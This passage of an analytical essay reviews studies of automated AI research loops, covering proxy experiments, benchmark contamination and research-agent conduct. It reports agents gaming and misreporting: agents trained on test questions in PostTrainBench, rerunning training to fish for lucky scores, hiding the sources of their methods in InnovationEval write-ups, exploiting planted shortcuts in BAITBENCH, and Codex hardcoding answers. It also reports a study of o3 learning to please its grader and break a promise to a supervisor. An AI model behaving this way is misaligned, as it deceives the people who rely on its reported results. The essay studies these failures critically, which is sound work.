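An 80% rate is useful for an experiment that takes little compute, but less reassuring for a loop in which each decision builds on the last. If each of 20 accepted edits independently had an 80% chance of helping at the larger size, about 16 would help, but nothing in the loop's records would identify the other four. The true figure for edits could be lower, because consecutive versions of a training recipe are often nearly identical, whereas the 25 collections differed a good deal. *Signal and Noise* predicts that rankings are more likely to change when scores are close or noisy. Consistent with this, Magnusson and colleagues found that their decisions were better on benchmarks where repeated runs agreed and the collections' scores lay far apart. At a billion parameters, the standard deviation of accuracy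 between seeds could be as high as two percentage points.

In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that small models can also misrank datasets when they are all trained with the same settings. Researchers usually do this to keep the comparison fair, but different data suits different settings, and a team training a large model will adjust the settings to the data it has chosen. The team therefore ranked 23 datasets by how well a larger model did when trained on each with settings tuned to it. When the small models used standard learning rates, their ranking had a correlation below 0.75 with the larger model's (1 would mean identical rankings).

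In one case, a small change in learning rate reversed the ranking of two datasets, with model size held fixed. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on a well-known collection of web text and on a version from which they had removed more of the repetition. The original did better on both validation loss and benchmarks at one ordinary learning rate, but the version with less repetition did better at a slightly higher one.

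Their explanation starts from a single training step. With learning rate η, the change in validation loss is roughly

−ηa + ½η²c

where a measures how well the step points towards lower validation loss, and c measures how much the curvature of the loss works against it. Suppose collection A has a = 3 and c = 30, while B has a = 2 and c = 10. At a rate of 0.05, A lowers the loss by 0.11 and B by 0.09, so A looks better. At 0.15, A still lowers it by 0.11 but B lowers it by 0.19. The two change places at a rate of 0.1. (Real learning rates and curvatures are different, but the arithmetic is the same.)

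When η is very small, the squared term almost vanishes and only a matters. Wang and colleagues therefore propose training the small models at a tenth to a hundredth of the usual rate. The small models come out worse, but their ranking becomes more informative, with correlations above 0.92 for all three model families tested. Researchers get a better decision by deliberately training worse models, which is odd if the score is seen as a direct measure of quality. They would not find this method by keeping whatever scores best. The larger models had at most a billion parameters, though, so the method still needs testing at the sizes that leading laboratories use.

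Reversals also occur in agents' own work. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) follows an agent that designed image classifiers, first a 5.8-million-parameter model that sorted pictures into 10 classes, then a 22-million-parameter model that sorted them into 100. On the small task, the agent found that switching off mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures, raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points. On the larger task, switching it on raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The effect of label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less certain of its answers, reversed in the same way.

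The model and the task changed together, so size may not be the only cause. The paper suggests that both methods help more when there are many similar classes. The agent also carried its old settings into the new phase without mentioning the change, and rechecked them only when a person prompted it.

The paper proposes recording the conditions under which each finding held and retesting the most important findings whenever those conditions change. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) makes the general point that small experiments alone can't show whether their results apply to large ones. Researchers have to train some larger models to check. The same caution applies to speed, since speeding up one calculation may save no time in a full training run.

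### From lower loss to better performance on tasks

Validation loss measures only how well a model predicts text, even when it falls at every model size. The case for trusting it as a guide to capability is that models with the same pre-training loss tend to do about equally well on tasks, even when they differ in size or in how much text they were trained on. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) accept this in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* but show how often the relationship fails to hold.

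In a reanalysis of an earlier study's results on 46 tasks, performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend. Lower loss was still useful on some of these tasks, because a sudden improvement is hard to forecast but is still an improvement. Some apparent failures also come from looking at too narrow a range of losses. One reading-comprehension task showed no trend in one set of models and a clearer one in another set whose losses varied more.

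The choice of held-out text can also change which training data looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a test of everyday reasoning, the two collections looked equally good for a given loss when the held-out text came from C4, but C4 looked much better when the held-out text was computer code. On a question-answering test, changing the held-out text reversed which collection looked better. Fixing the held-out text prevents an agent from choosing an easy one, but the fixed text may still be a poor choice.

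Karpathy's results show a small gap between validation loss and task performance. Validation loss barely changed between the recipe before autoresearch and the one after it, from 0.71854 to 0.71808, because Karpathy used the gain to shorten training. Average CORE score still rose from 0.257 to 0.269. The loss understated the improvement on tasks here, but it could as easily overstate it in another case.

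One problem with validation loss is that it is an average, so it doesn't show where a model improved. Two models can have the same loss when one is better at names and dates and the other at grammar. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore predicts task performance from the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier task scores. Magnusson and colleagues made small-model experiments more predictive by recording how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. With that change, five benchmarks, including two of programming, became more than 80% predictable at a billion parameters from experiments using 0.01% of the compute.

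### RSI Bench and the distance to zero

On December 2, 2026, the AI data and evaluation company Scale released a test of how well agents do this sort of research. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks in ten areas, from choosing training data to making finished models run more efficiently. Each task gives the agent a working baseline and up to 12 hours of computing on one H100 chip or the equivalent. The agent can check its progress with a validation script without limit, but its score comes from a hidden test.

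That score is the share of the gap between the baseline and a theoretical best that the agent closes. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent reaches 74%, it has gained 63 of a possible 89 points, or 71%. Scale tested 13 models, giving each three attempts at every task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7% of the gap on average, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On pre-training tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

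Yi and Gosai conclude that agents barely improve pre-training. They may be right, but the 6.2% isn't enough to show it, because the theoretical best used to calculate it may be something like zero loss. No model can reach zero loss on unseen text, because people don't write predictably enough for every token to be predicted with certainty. Suppose an agent lowers the loss from a baseline of 1.00 bits per byte to 0.95, which closes 5% of the gap to zero. That would be a poor result on a task where full marks are attainable, but if the best possible loss with that budget were 0.90, the agent would have made half of the possible improvement.

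So the pre-training figure isn't directly comparable with the scores in other areas. Comparing the agent's result with that of skilled people working under the same limits would be more informative, as would converting the fall in loss into the computing time it saves. The benchmark is more reliable for comparing models on the same tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 29.7%, up from 24.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which was released about a month earlier. Even in these comparisons, tasks with unreachable ceilings contribute little to the average, so an agent could double its pre-training gains without raising the average much.

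## Checking whether test questions leaked into training

A benchmark is a more direct measure of a skill people want than validation loss is, but test questions that leak into the training data can inflate the score. Karpathy's loop avoids most of this risk by forbidding the agent to change the data. An agent that picks its own data can train on test questions deliberately or through carelessness, such as using a dataset without checking where it came from.

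### How test questions reach a model

The oldest route is through web text, since many benchmarks are on public websites and developers train models on text collected from the web. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) used a search engine for very large bodies of text to look for test questions in DCLM-baseline, a collection of web text for training language models. It found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and 16.2% of those in MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. It also found 32.6% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A single crawl of the web from January 2025 contained fewer, probably because DCLM-baseline is larger and draws on ten years of crawls.

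Test questions also get into training data through derived datasets, which people build from older datasets that may include rewritten test questions. A search for exact wording misses rewritten questions. Outsiders usually can't search at all, because most leading developers don't release their training data (*Test of Time*, 2025). One alternative is to examine the model. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a detector whose score rose above 90% every time the researchers trained a model on the dataset being checked. The contamination also carried over to related datasets, so a high score doesn't prove that a model saw a particular test.

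Synthetic data, which AI models write to train other models, can follow a test closely without copying any of its sentences. This happens when somebody gives the writing model the test questions as a pattern, or a list of the questions the trained model got wrong. There is no sharp line between practising a skill and practising a test, so an agent that studies its model's mistakes, as a good researcher would, can easily end up training the model for the test.

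Finally, an agent can train directly on the test questions, even by accident. For example, the public copy of BFCL, a benchmark of whether models can call software functions correctly, stores its test questions under the label "train".

### How many points a leak is worth

Suppose a model can really answer 60% of the questions on a test. A tenth of the questions leaked into its training data, and it answers 95% of those correctly. Its score is

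0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 95% = 63.5%

If p is the true accuracy, f the share of questions that leaked and q the accuracy on the leaked questions, the leak adds f(q − p) to the score. Here that is 0.1 × 35, or 3.5 points.

Research loops are often used to find much smaller gains. For example, the agent that designed image classifiers found a change that raised accuracy by 0.68 percentage points. With the accuracies above, a leak of 2% of the questions, or ten questions on a 500-question test, would produce a gain of that size.

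A leak does the most damage when it affects only one of the two recipes that a loop is comparing. If the same tenth of the questions leaked into both, and an edit raises true accuracy from 60% to 62%, the score rises from 63.5% to 65.3%. The measured gain is 1.8 points instead of 2, and the loop still correctly keeps the edit. But if the edit adds a contaminated dataset and doesn't improve true accuracy, the score rises from 60% to 63.5% and the loop wrongly keeps it. The loop would even choose this edit over one that raises true accuracy by two points.

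Leaks also inflate the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones. With the same tenth leaked, a model whose true accuracy is 20% gains 7.5 points, while one at 90% gains half a point. All these figures assume that the model has memorized the leaked questions. DCLM-baseline contains over a quarter of MMLU, but each question may appear only once among trillions of words, and a model trained on that data may not retain most of them. The share of questions found in the data therefore sets an upper limit on how much leaks can inflate the score.

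### PostTrainBench

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) let research agents choose their own training data, then checked whether the agents had used test questions for training. The agents did post-training, which turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. Each agent received one of four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and one of seven benchmarks to improve on. It had ten hours on one H100 chip and internet access, but no starting code or data. It could run the evaluation while it worked, so the test wasn't strictly hidden.

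The rules forbade agents from training on test questions, changing the scoring code or submitting any other model. An AI judge inspected the code and data of each run, and a run that broke the rules got the untrained model's score. Each leading agent attempted all 28 combinations of model and benchmark three times, for a total of 84 runs.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a weighted average of 23.2%. The official post-trained versions of the same four models averaged 51.1%. The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which official post-training adds few points. In the table, "with examples" means the researchers gave the base model no further training but put a few solved examples in its prompt.

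| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
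| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' average score, but putting a few examples in the prompt produces two thirds of that gain without any training. Base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format, so a score can rise a long way without a leak or much new ability. The agent's entire lead over base models with examples comes from function calling, which contributes about 5.5 points to a lead of 5.1 under the paper's weights. On the other six benchmarks together, the agent did slightly worse than base models with examples, partly because runs that broke the rules got the base score.

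Agents sometimes beat a model's developers on narrow targets. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, while Google's version scores 67%. Google was building a general assistant, whereas the agent used its whole budget on one benchmark, and Rank and colleagues caution that its model is less general. The same agent also trained on BFCL's test questions in runs with three of the four base models, apparently because the questions were labeled "train" and it assumed they were training data. The judge presumably cleared the 89% run, since it would otherwise have received a score near zero, but readers would want to see the model tested on new function-calling questions before believing the 22-point lead.

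Rank and colleagues extended the evaluation to more agents and counted 23 contamination flags across five of them. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 in its 84 runs. Eight of those were on HumanEval, which it attempted only 12 times, so if each flag was a separate run, it broke the rules in two thirds of its HumanEval attempts. Some agents trained directly on the test or copied individual questions into data they described as synthetic. Others wrote new material based on the questions their model had failed, or used a public dataset that contained problems derived from the test. In one case Opus 4.6 copied problems and made superficial changes that hid their origin.

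The agents generally knew the rule, and several restated it in their notes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never broke it and still came second with 21.6%, which is within the run-to-run variation in Opus 4.6's score. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but their results support this only weakly. Gemini followed the rule despite being one of the strongest agents, while two much weaker agents, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, were among those that trained on test material.

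The judge can flag clean runs and miss real leaks. It probably catches copied questions more easily than data derived from them, because it can read the code that loads a test, while a derived dataset looks like any other. Giving flagged runs the base score keeps detected leaks out of the average, but not the ones the judge missed.

In the later ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent reaches 27.9%, against the same 51.1% for the official models. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) gives newer results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5% and the official model 44.8%. Comparing these figures with the earlier ones doesn't measure progress, because they leave out three base models and even the official score is different. The results are still uneven across tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the official model on function calling, 93.5% to 84.0%, but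 scored 13.6% on creative writing, against the official model's 49.2%.

Developers now also build systems specifically to raise scores on PostTrainBench, a benchmark of research agents. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several, including one that organises the search for training data and another that gives the agent fixed procedures for planning, training and evaluation. Now that the benchmark is a target, its own test questions could leak into how people design and train these agents.

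### Old questions and fresh ones

The most direct check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the model scores lower on them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K with a new test called GSM1k. Mistral Small fell from 66.8% to 60.5% and Xwin-Math-7B from 52.9% to 42.8%, while Llama-2-70B fell only from 53.8% to 51.6%.

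Some rankings changed too. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 was 3.1 points ahead of Llama-2-70B on the old questions and 2.1 points behind on the new ones. Xwin-Math-7B fell from less than a point behind Llama to almost nine behind. Harder questions could explain a general fall in scores, but they wouldn't easily explain why one model lost ten points and another two.

More recent comparisons also find mixed results. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) replaced the names and concepts in a set of logic puzzles, for example changing "animal" to "angel". Falcon3 10B did significantly worse on the altered puzzles, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B did not. With ordinary prompting, Gemini's score rose from 89.7% to 99.3%. However, changing the names only tests whether a model memorised the wording. A model that had learned the form of these puzzles from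 leaked examples would still pass.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested directly for memorisation by hiding part of a test item and asking the model to fill it in. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed the hidden part much more often for older benchmarks than for newly generated ones. This suggests that newer models recognise old tests, but their success at guessing a missing answer option doesn't show how much that recognition raises their scores.

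The largest comparison suggests that leaks rarely change which model ranks higher. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) uses existing results from 47 public models on the original and paraphrased versions of 3,691 questions from four benchmarks. The models' rankings on the two versions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. When newly generated questions replaced the paraphrases, the correlation was 0.972.

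Paraphrasing a question can make it harder even for models that were not trained on the original. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible end to a story, these clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted a clean model's drop from every other model's drop. The median remaining drop was zero, 95% were 3.5 points or less, and the largest was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

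The researchers checked that the method could find a leak by applying it to models that others had deliberately trained on the tests. The most heavily contaminated model fell 17 places on GSM8K when the questions were paraphrased. But the method missed models trained on the paraphrases themselves, and only the newly generated questions exposed those.

This is reassuring about rankings of public models, but much less so about research loops. The 47 models are also from the generation of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. Their ranking held because they were far apart in ability and had mostly seen the old tests to a similar extent. A research loop compares nearly identical recipes, and if it edits the training data, it can leak test questions into the data for only one of them. Xiao and Cheng expect rankings to go wrong in that situation.

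*CoEval* (2026) demonstrates the effect of such a one-sided leak with a half-billion-parameter model trained to memorise 200 public science questions. The model scored 100% on those questions, ahead of OpenAI's far stronger GPT-4o mini at 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, GPT-4o mini scored 81% and the small model 74%. But the small model had scored only 53% on the fresh questions before this training, so training on the leaked questions raised its score on new ones by 21 points. A loop that discarded the whole gain because of the leak would have discarded this real improvement too.

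### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It consists of 500 reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests then check its solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it because some of the tests rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low, and models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes scores too high.

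For the first of these, engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that the report never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features not requested in the report.

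Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If solving them requires inside knowledge, a model without it can't score much above 84%, even if the 362 problems that nobody re-audited are all sound. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

The evidence of leaks came from a separate investigation, in which OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem to try to elicit details that could have come only from training. For some problems, all three models reproduced either the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the report. This shows that those problems were in their training data, but OpenAI didn't estimate how much the exposure raised their scores.

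The two faults make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the report didn't mention, and the model recalled it from a later version of the software in its written reasoning. A human expert might have remembered it too, so using such knowledge isn't always cheating. Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (6 points). The model may have guessed some of the 31 answers. But once models can solve nearly all the fair problems, most of the remaining points are for problems where remembering the answer helps, so a loop that kept whatever raised this score would tend to favour memory over skill.

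Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified as flawed on its page for the benchmark. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, although the same investigation found some leaks there too. These were rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. For the longer term, OpenAI favours tests that experts write in private and trained reviewers grade, which takes far more work. Open mathematical problems are another option, since they have no known answers to leak.

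### When leaked questions teach a real skill

The small model in *CoEval* both memorised answers and improved. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) examined when a leak leads to memorisation and when it leads to improvement. They continued the pre-training of four base models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. They trained one version with five copies of two tests, GSM8K and the programming test MBPP, mixed into the first 2 billion tokens, and another without them. Both versions then went through the same post-training, which contained no leaked questions.

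Scores on the leaked tests jumped when the questions appeared in the training data, then fell back as training continued. By the end of pre-training, the contaminated and clean models scored nearly the same, so a check at that point would have found almost nothing. But the contaminated models had retained something from the leak, and the gap reappeared after post-training on similar tasks. It was above two points in all but one case and reached four in the smallest model.

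The contaminated models kept different things depending on the kind of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers, they had a larger lead on the leaked tests but not on two related clean ones, GSM-Plus and HumanEval, so the extra points came from memory. After reinforcement learning, in which a model tries its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones, they also did somewhat better on the clean tests. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect two causes, that test questions are unusually good training material and that the leaked copies had exactly the same format as the later evaluation. Learning the format would be a much smaller achievement than learning to reason better.

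On the mathematics tests, the difference between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning grew with model size. Larger models had a bigger advantage limited to the leaked tests after supervised fine-tuning, while after reinforcement learning their advantage was spread more evenly between the leaked and clean tests.

The effects are small, however. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and for a score near 50% the paper's formula gives a margin of error of almost four points either way on the gap between two models, without counting random variation between training runs. Most of the gaps could therefore be chance when taken individually, and the evidence depends on their recurring across models and subjects. Models of 4 billion parameters are also very small by current standards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives reason to be wary of reinforcement-learning gains in particular,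 because it attributes unreliable results in that field to contamination.

If the finding holds at larger sizes, it matters a good deal for automated research, because every agent in PostTrainBench relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, the method that memorises. Only the Claude agents used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of its tasks. A leak during pre-training could also go unnoticed until months later, when a different agent's post-training brought out the memorised answers and that agent got credit for the gain. The judge in PostTrainBench would find nothing wrong, because the agent's own data would be clean, and only fresh questions would show how much of the gain was real.

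## Checking how the research agent obtained its score

A reported gain can be false even when the model's training data is clean. In an automated research loop, the agent trains the model, tests it and writes the report, and whoever runs the loop judges the agent by the improvement it reports. The agent can report an improvement by building a better model, but also by repeating a noisy test until the result looks good, exploiting a pattern that exists only in the test data, or writing the answers into its code. The robustness argument assumes that researchers test the product itself, but in a loop like this the agent does most of the testing.

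### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye described in October 2026, covers the whole research process from idea to write-up. The agents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch then compared their results with those of a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. That paper is on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

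On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique improved nothing, although its write-up reported a gain.

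Both agents struggled to make progress, so they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned the repeats in passing in its write-up, for some of the scores, and Sol didn't mention its own. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating rather than confusion, but they argue that the extra points shouldn't count either way.

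The write-ups also described the agents' mechanisms in detail, even though those mechanisms did little. They barely acknowledged the earlier work the mechanisms were based on. None of this was directly untrue, so someone checking the write-ups sentence by sentence could have passed them.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing the study. Both had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its account never mentioned SDPO, though it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original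 result.

Astra's case is different from the lucky reruns, because the model it trained may really have been better. What its report got wrong was where the improvement came from. A laboratory that believed it would overestimate the agent's ability to find the next technique, which no paper describes yet. (InnovationEval has so far used only one paper, so the percentages may not hold for other techniques.)

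### Why repeating a run inflates the score

Suppose that one recipe, trained again and again, gives scores that vary by about half a point either way (a standard deviation of 0.5, on the usual bell curve). The best of n runs then beats the average by about

0.5 × d(n)

where d(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. For ten runs d is 1.54, so the best is about 0.8 points ahead. For a hundred runs d is 2.51, and the best is about 1.25 points ahead. Most of the inflation comes from the first few repeats, which makes it easy to miss in a record of hundreds of experiments.

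None of that lead is real, because identical recipes have identical true gains.

Retraining the winning recipe with new seeds exposes the inflation, because the new runs are unlikely to be as lucky as the original. The average of five new runs should land near the recipe's ordinary score, and the 0.8-point lead should mostly disappear. The checker has to leave the original run out of that average and train the baseline the same number of times. With five runs on each side, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/5), or 0.32 points. That is precise enough to cast serious doubt on a claimed lead of 0.8 points but far too imprecise for a lead of 0.2. Putting a lead of 0.2 two standard errors above zero takes about 50 runs on each side.

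When a loop keeps few edits, repeating each kept one five times takes little extra compute. Ning and colleagues' agents kept 45 of 1,197 trials, so training each kept recipe five more times would have added 225 runs, less than a fifth of the original search. Fifty repeats of each would have added 2,250 runs, nearly twice the original search. A laboratory can therefore check large gains easily, but an automated loop makes much of its progress through small gains, which take more repeats to check.

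An agent that compares recipes by their best runs will also favour unstable ones. If two recipes have the same average score but one has a standard deviation of one point and the other half a point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average for the first and 0.8 for the second.

A company that needs only one good model can reasonably train ten and release the best, if a fresh test confirms that it is better. But it is a mistake to credit the recipe with the difference and build later experiments on that recipe.

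### Shortcuts in the data

Rerunning the agent's program with new seeds won't expose a shortcut that works on every run. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) plants such shortcuts in three small prediction tasks. In each task, the agent gets a table of records with 50 numbers apiece and has to predict one more value for each record. It edits its program, scores it on a public test set and tries again until time runs out. The researchers then score the final program on held-out records with the shortcut removed.

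In one task, several records come from the same source, much as a hospital may have several records for one patient. The value to predict is

y = (a part that depends on the 50 numbers) + (an offset for that source) + noise

A program can learn the first part legitimately. The offset is unrelated to the 50 numbers, but the same sources appear in the training and public test sets, so a program can get a source's offset by averaging its known values. The held-out records come from new sources, so the lookup doesn't work on them. In another task, each public test record has near-copies in the training data with the same answer. In the last task, the labels are coin flips, and the right response is to report that there is nothing to learn.

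Seven agents each attempted 180 runs. In half of the runs, the instructions also warned against leakage, duplicates and similar shortcuts. Two AI judges decided whether each final program was reward hacking. The table gives the percentage of runs in which they found reward hacking.

| Agent | Asked only for a high score | Also warned against shortcuts | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.1 |
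| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 | 50.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 | 20.8 |
| Overall | 60.2 | 54.0 | 57.1 |

Kimi's rate is low mostly because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the others, its rate was 46.8%. The warning lowered the overall rate by only about six percentage points, and GPT-5.4 accounts for most of the drop. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

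The agents usually recognised the problem. Another AI judge reviewed the runs that both judges had labelled as reward hacking, and for six of the seven agents it found signs of awareness in at least 88% of those runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro often presented the shortcut as a successful strategy.

"Cheating" is a harsh word for some of these runs, because in half of them the researchers asked for a high public score and said nothing about new sources. A program that looks up returning patients might even be useful in a hospital that sees the same patients again, but the reported gain would mislead anyone who expected it to hold for new patients. In the two tasks with something to learn, every program labelled as reward hacking did worse on the held-out records. Their median rise in prediction error was 1.005, compared with 0.012 for the other programs. The judges had seen the held-out scores, so the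 gap doesn't independently confirm their labels, but it shows how large the false gains were.

Agents used the shortcut in 82.5% of judgements on the repeated-source task and in 16.3% on the coin-flip task. Overall, the rate fell from 70.7% with 100 records to 47.9% with 100,000, and Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data makes a legitimate pattern easier to fit. The rate didn't fall on the repeated-source task, where looking up the source remained the easiest way to get a high score. These are artificial tasks with deliberately placed shortcuts, and none of the seven agents is a leading model now, so 57% is not an estimate of how often current research agents report false gains.

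### Answers written into the code

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, July 2026) reports a loophole that nobody planted. The researchers ran a loop like Karpathy's on a real problem from their own app, which helps people memorise the Quran. Given an error-filled speech transcript, a program had to identify the verses a person had recited, split the transcript by verse, and reject recordings that weren't recitations. Its score was the sum of three error rates, so lower was better. A program that did nothing scored 2.0.

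Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, had three runs each, with up to an hour or 30 experiments per run. Claude Code averaged 0.078 and Codex 0.007, where lower is better, so Codex appeared eleven times better. But all three Codex programs contained verse numbers copied in for individual recordings. Every verse has a six-digit number, so the researchers could count the copied ones, and they found 39, 19 and 41. Claude Code's programs contained none. Two of the Codex runs even scored better than the official answers, which is a good reason to inspect the code. The official answers contained two inconsistently labelled items and scored about 0.008.

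Askarbekuly and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a held-out test and told the agents about it. They also stopped showing the agents the expected answers to items the agents had got wrong, and isolated the runs from one another. The hardcoding disappeared, and so did Codex's large lead. On the held-out recordings, Codex was still better at finding and splitting verses, with an error of 0.085 against Claude Code's 0.121, but it failed to reject one recording that wasn't a recitation. Because the researchers changed four things at once, it is unclear which one stopped the hardcoding.

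Codex had done real research as well as copying answers. Its advantage on the main task appeared to be a factor of eleven based on the first score, but was about 1.4 in the second study. The app now uses the best program from the second study, which made about a tenth as many errors on held-out data as the program people had refined by hand over months.

The difference between the agents is striking but rests on three runs of each. It also doesn't make Claude the safe choice, because the Claude models took shortcuts most often in BAITBENCH. Gemini 3.1 Pro never trained on test data in PostTrainBench but took BAITBENCH's shortcuts in 62% of runs, so an agent's clean record in one set-up is weak evidence about how it will behave in another.

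### When the trained model aims at its grader

The trained model can also inflate a score, in which case even an honest research agent will report a false gain. Reinforcement learning may teach the model to do the task well, or to infer what the grader (usually a program that scores its answers) rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, the model's behavior doesn't show which it has learned.

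Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain habit, such as using double quotation marks in code, while the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured

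gap = (rate of the habit when the grader likes it and the developer doesn't) − (rate when the developer likes it and the grader doesn't)

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that follows the developer has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero. The researchers tested the method on three models, trained to please the grader, users and the developer respectively. The method identified the right party in most cases, but it often failed for the model trained to please users.

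They then applied it to four stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capability, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The growth was clear on some tests but doubtful on others.

The largest effect was in a test of honesty, in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but could finish its task only by using it. An early version of the model broke its promise 40% of the time when, according to its documents, the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 points. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. Training a model to game coding tests had a similar effect. On one coding habit, the gap was 33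 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that other researchers had trained to reward-hack.

The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports that the same method found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's course project, and the two training runs may have differed in many ways, but it is evidence against assuming that this kind of training always produces reward-seeking.

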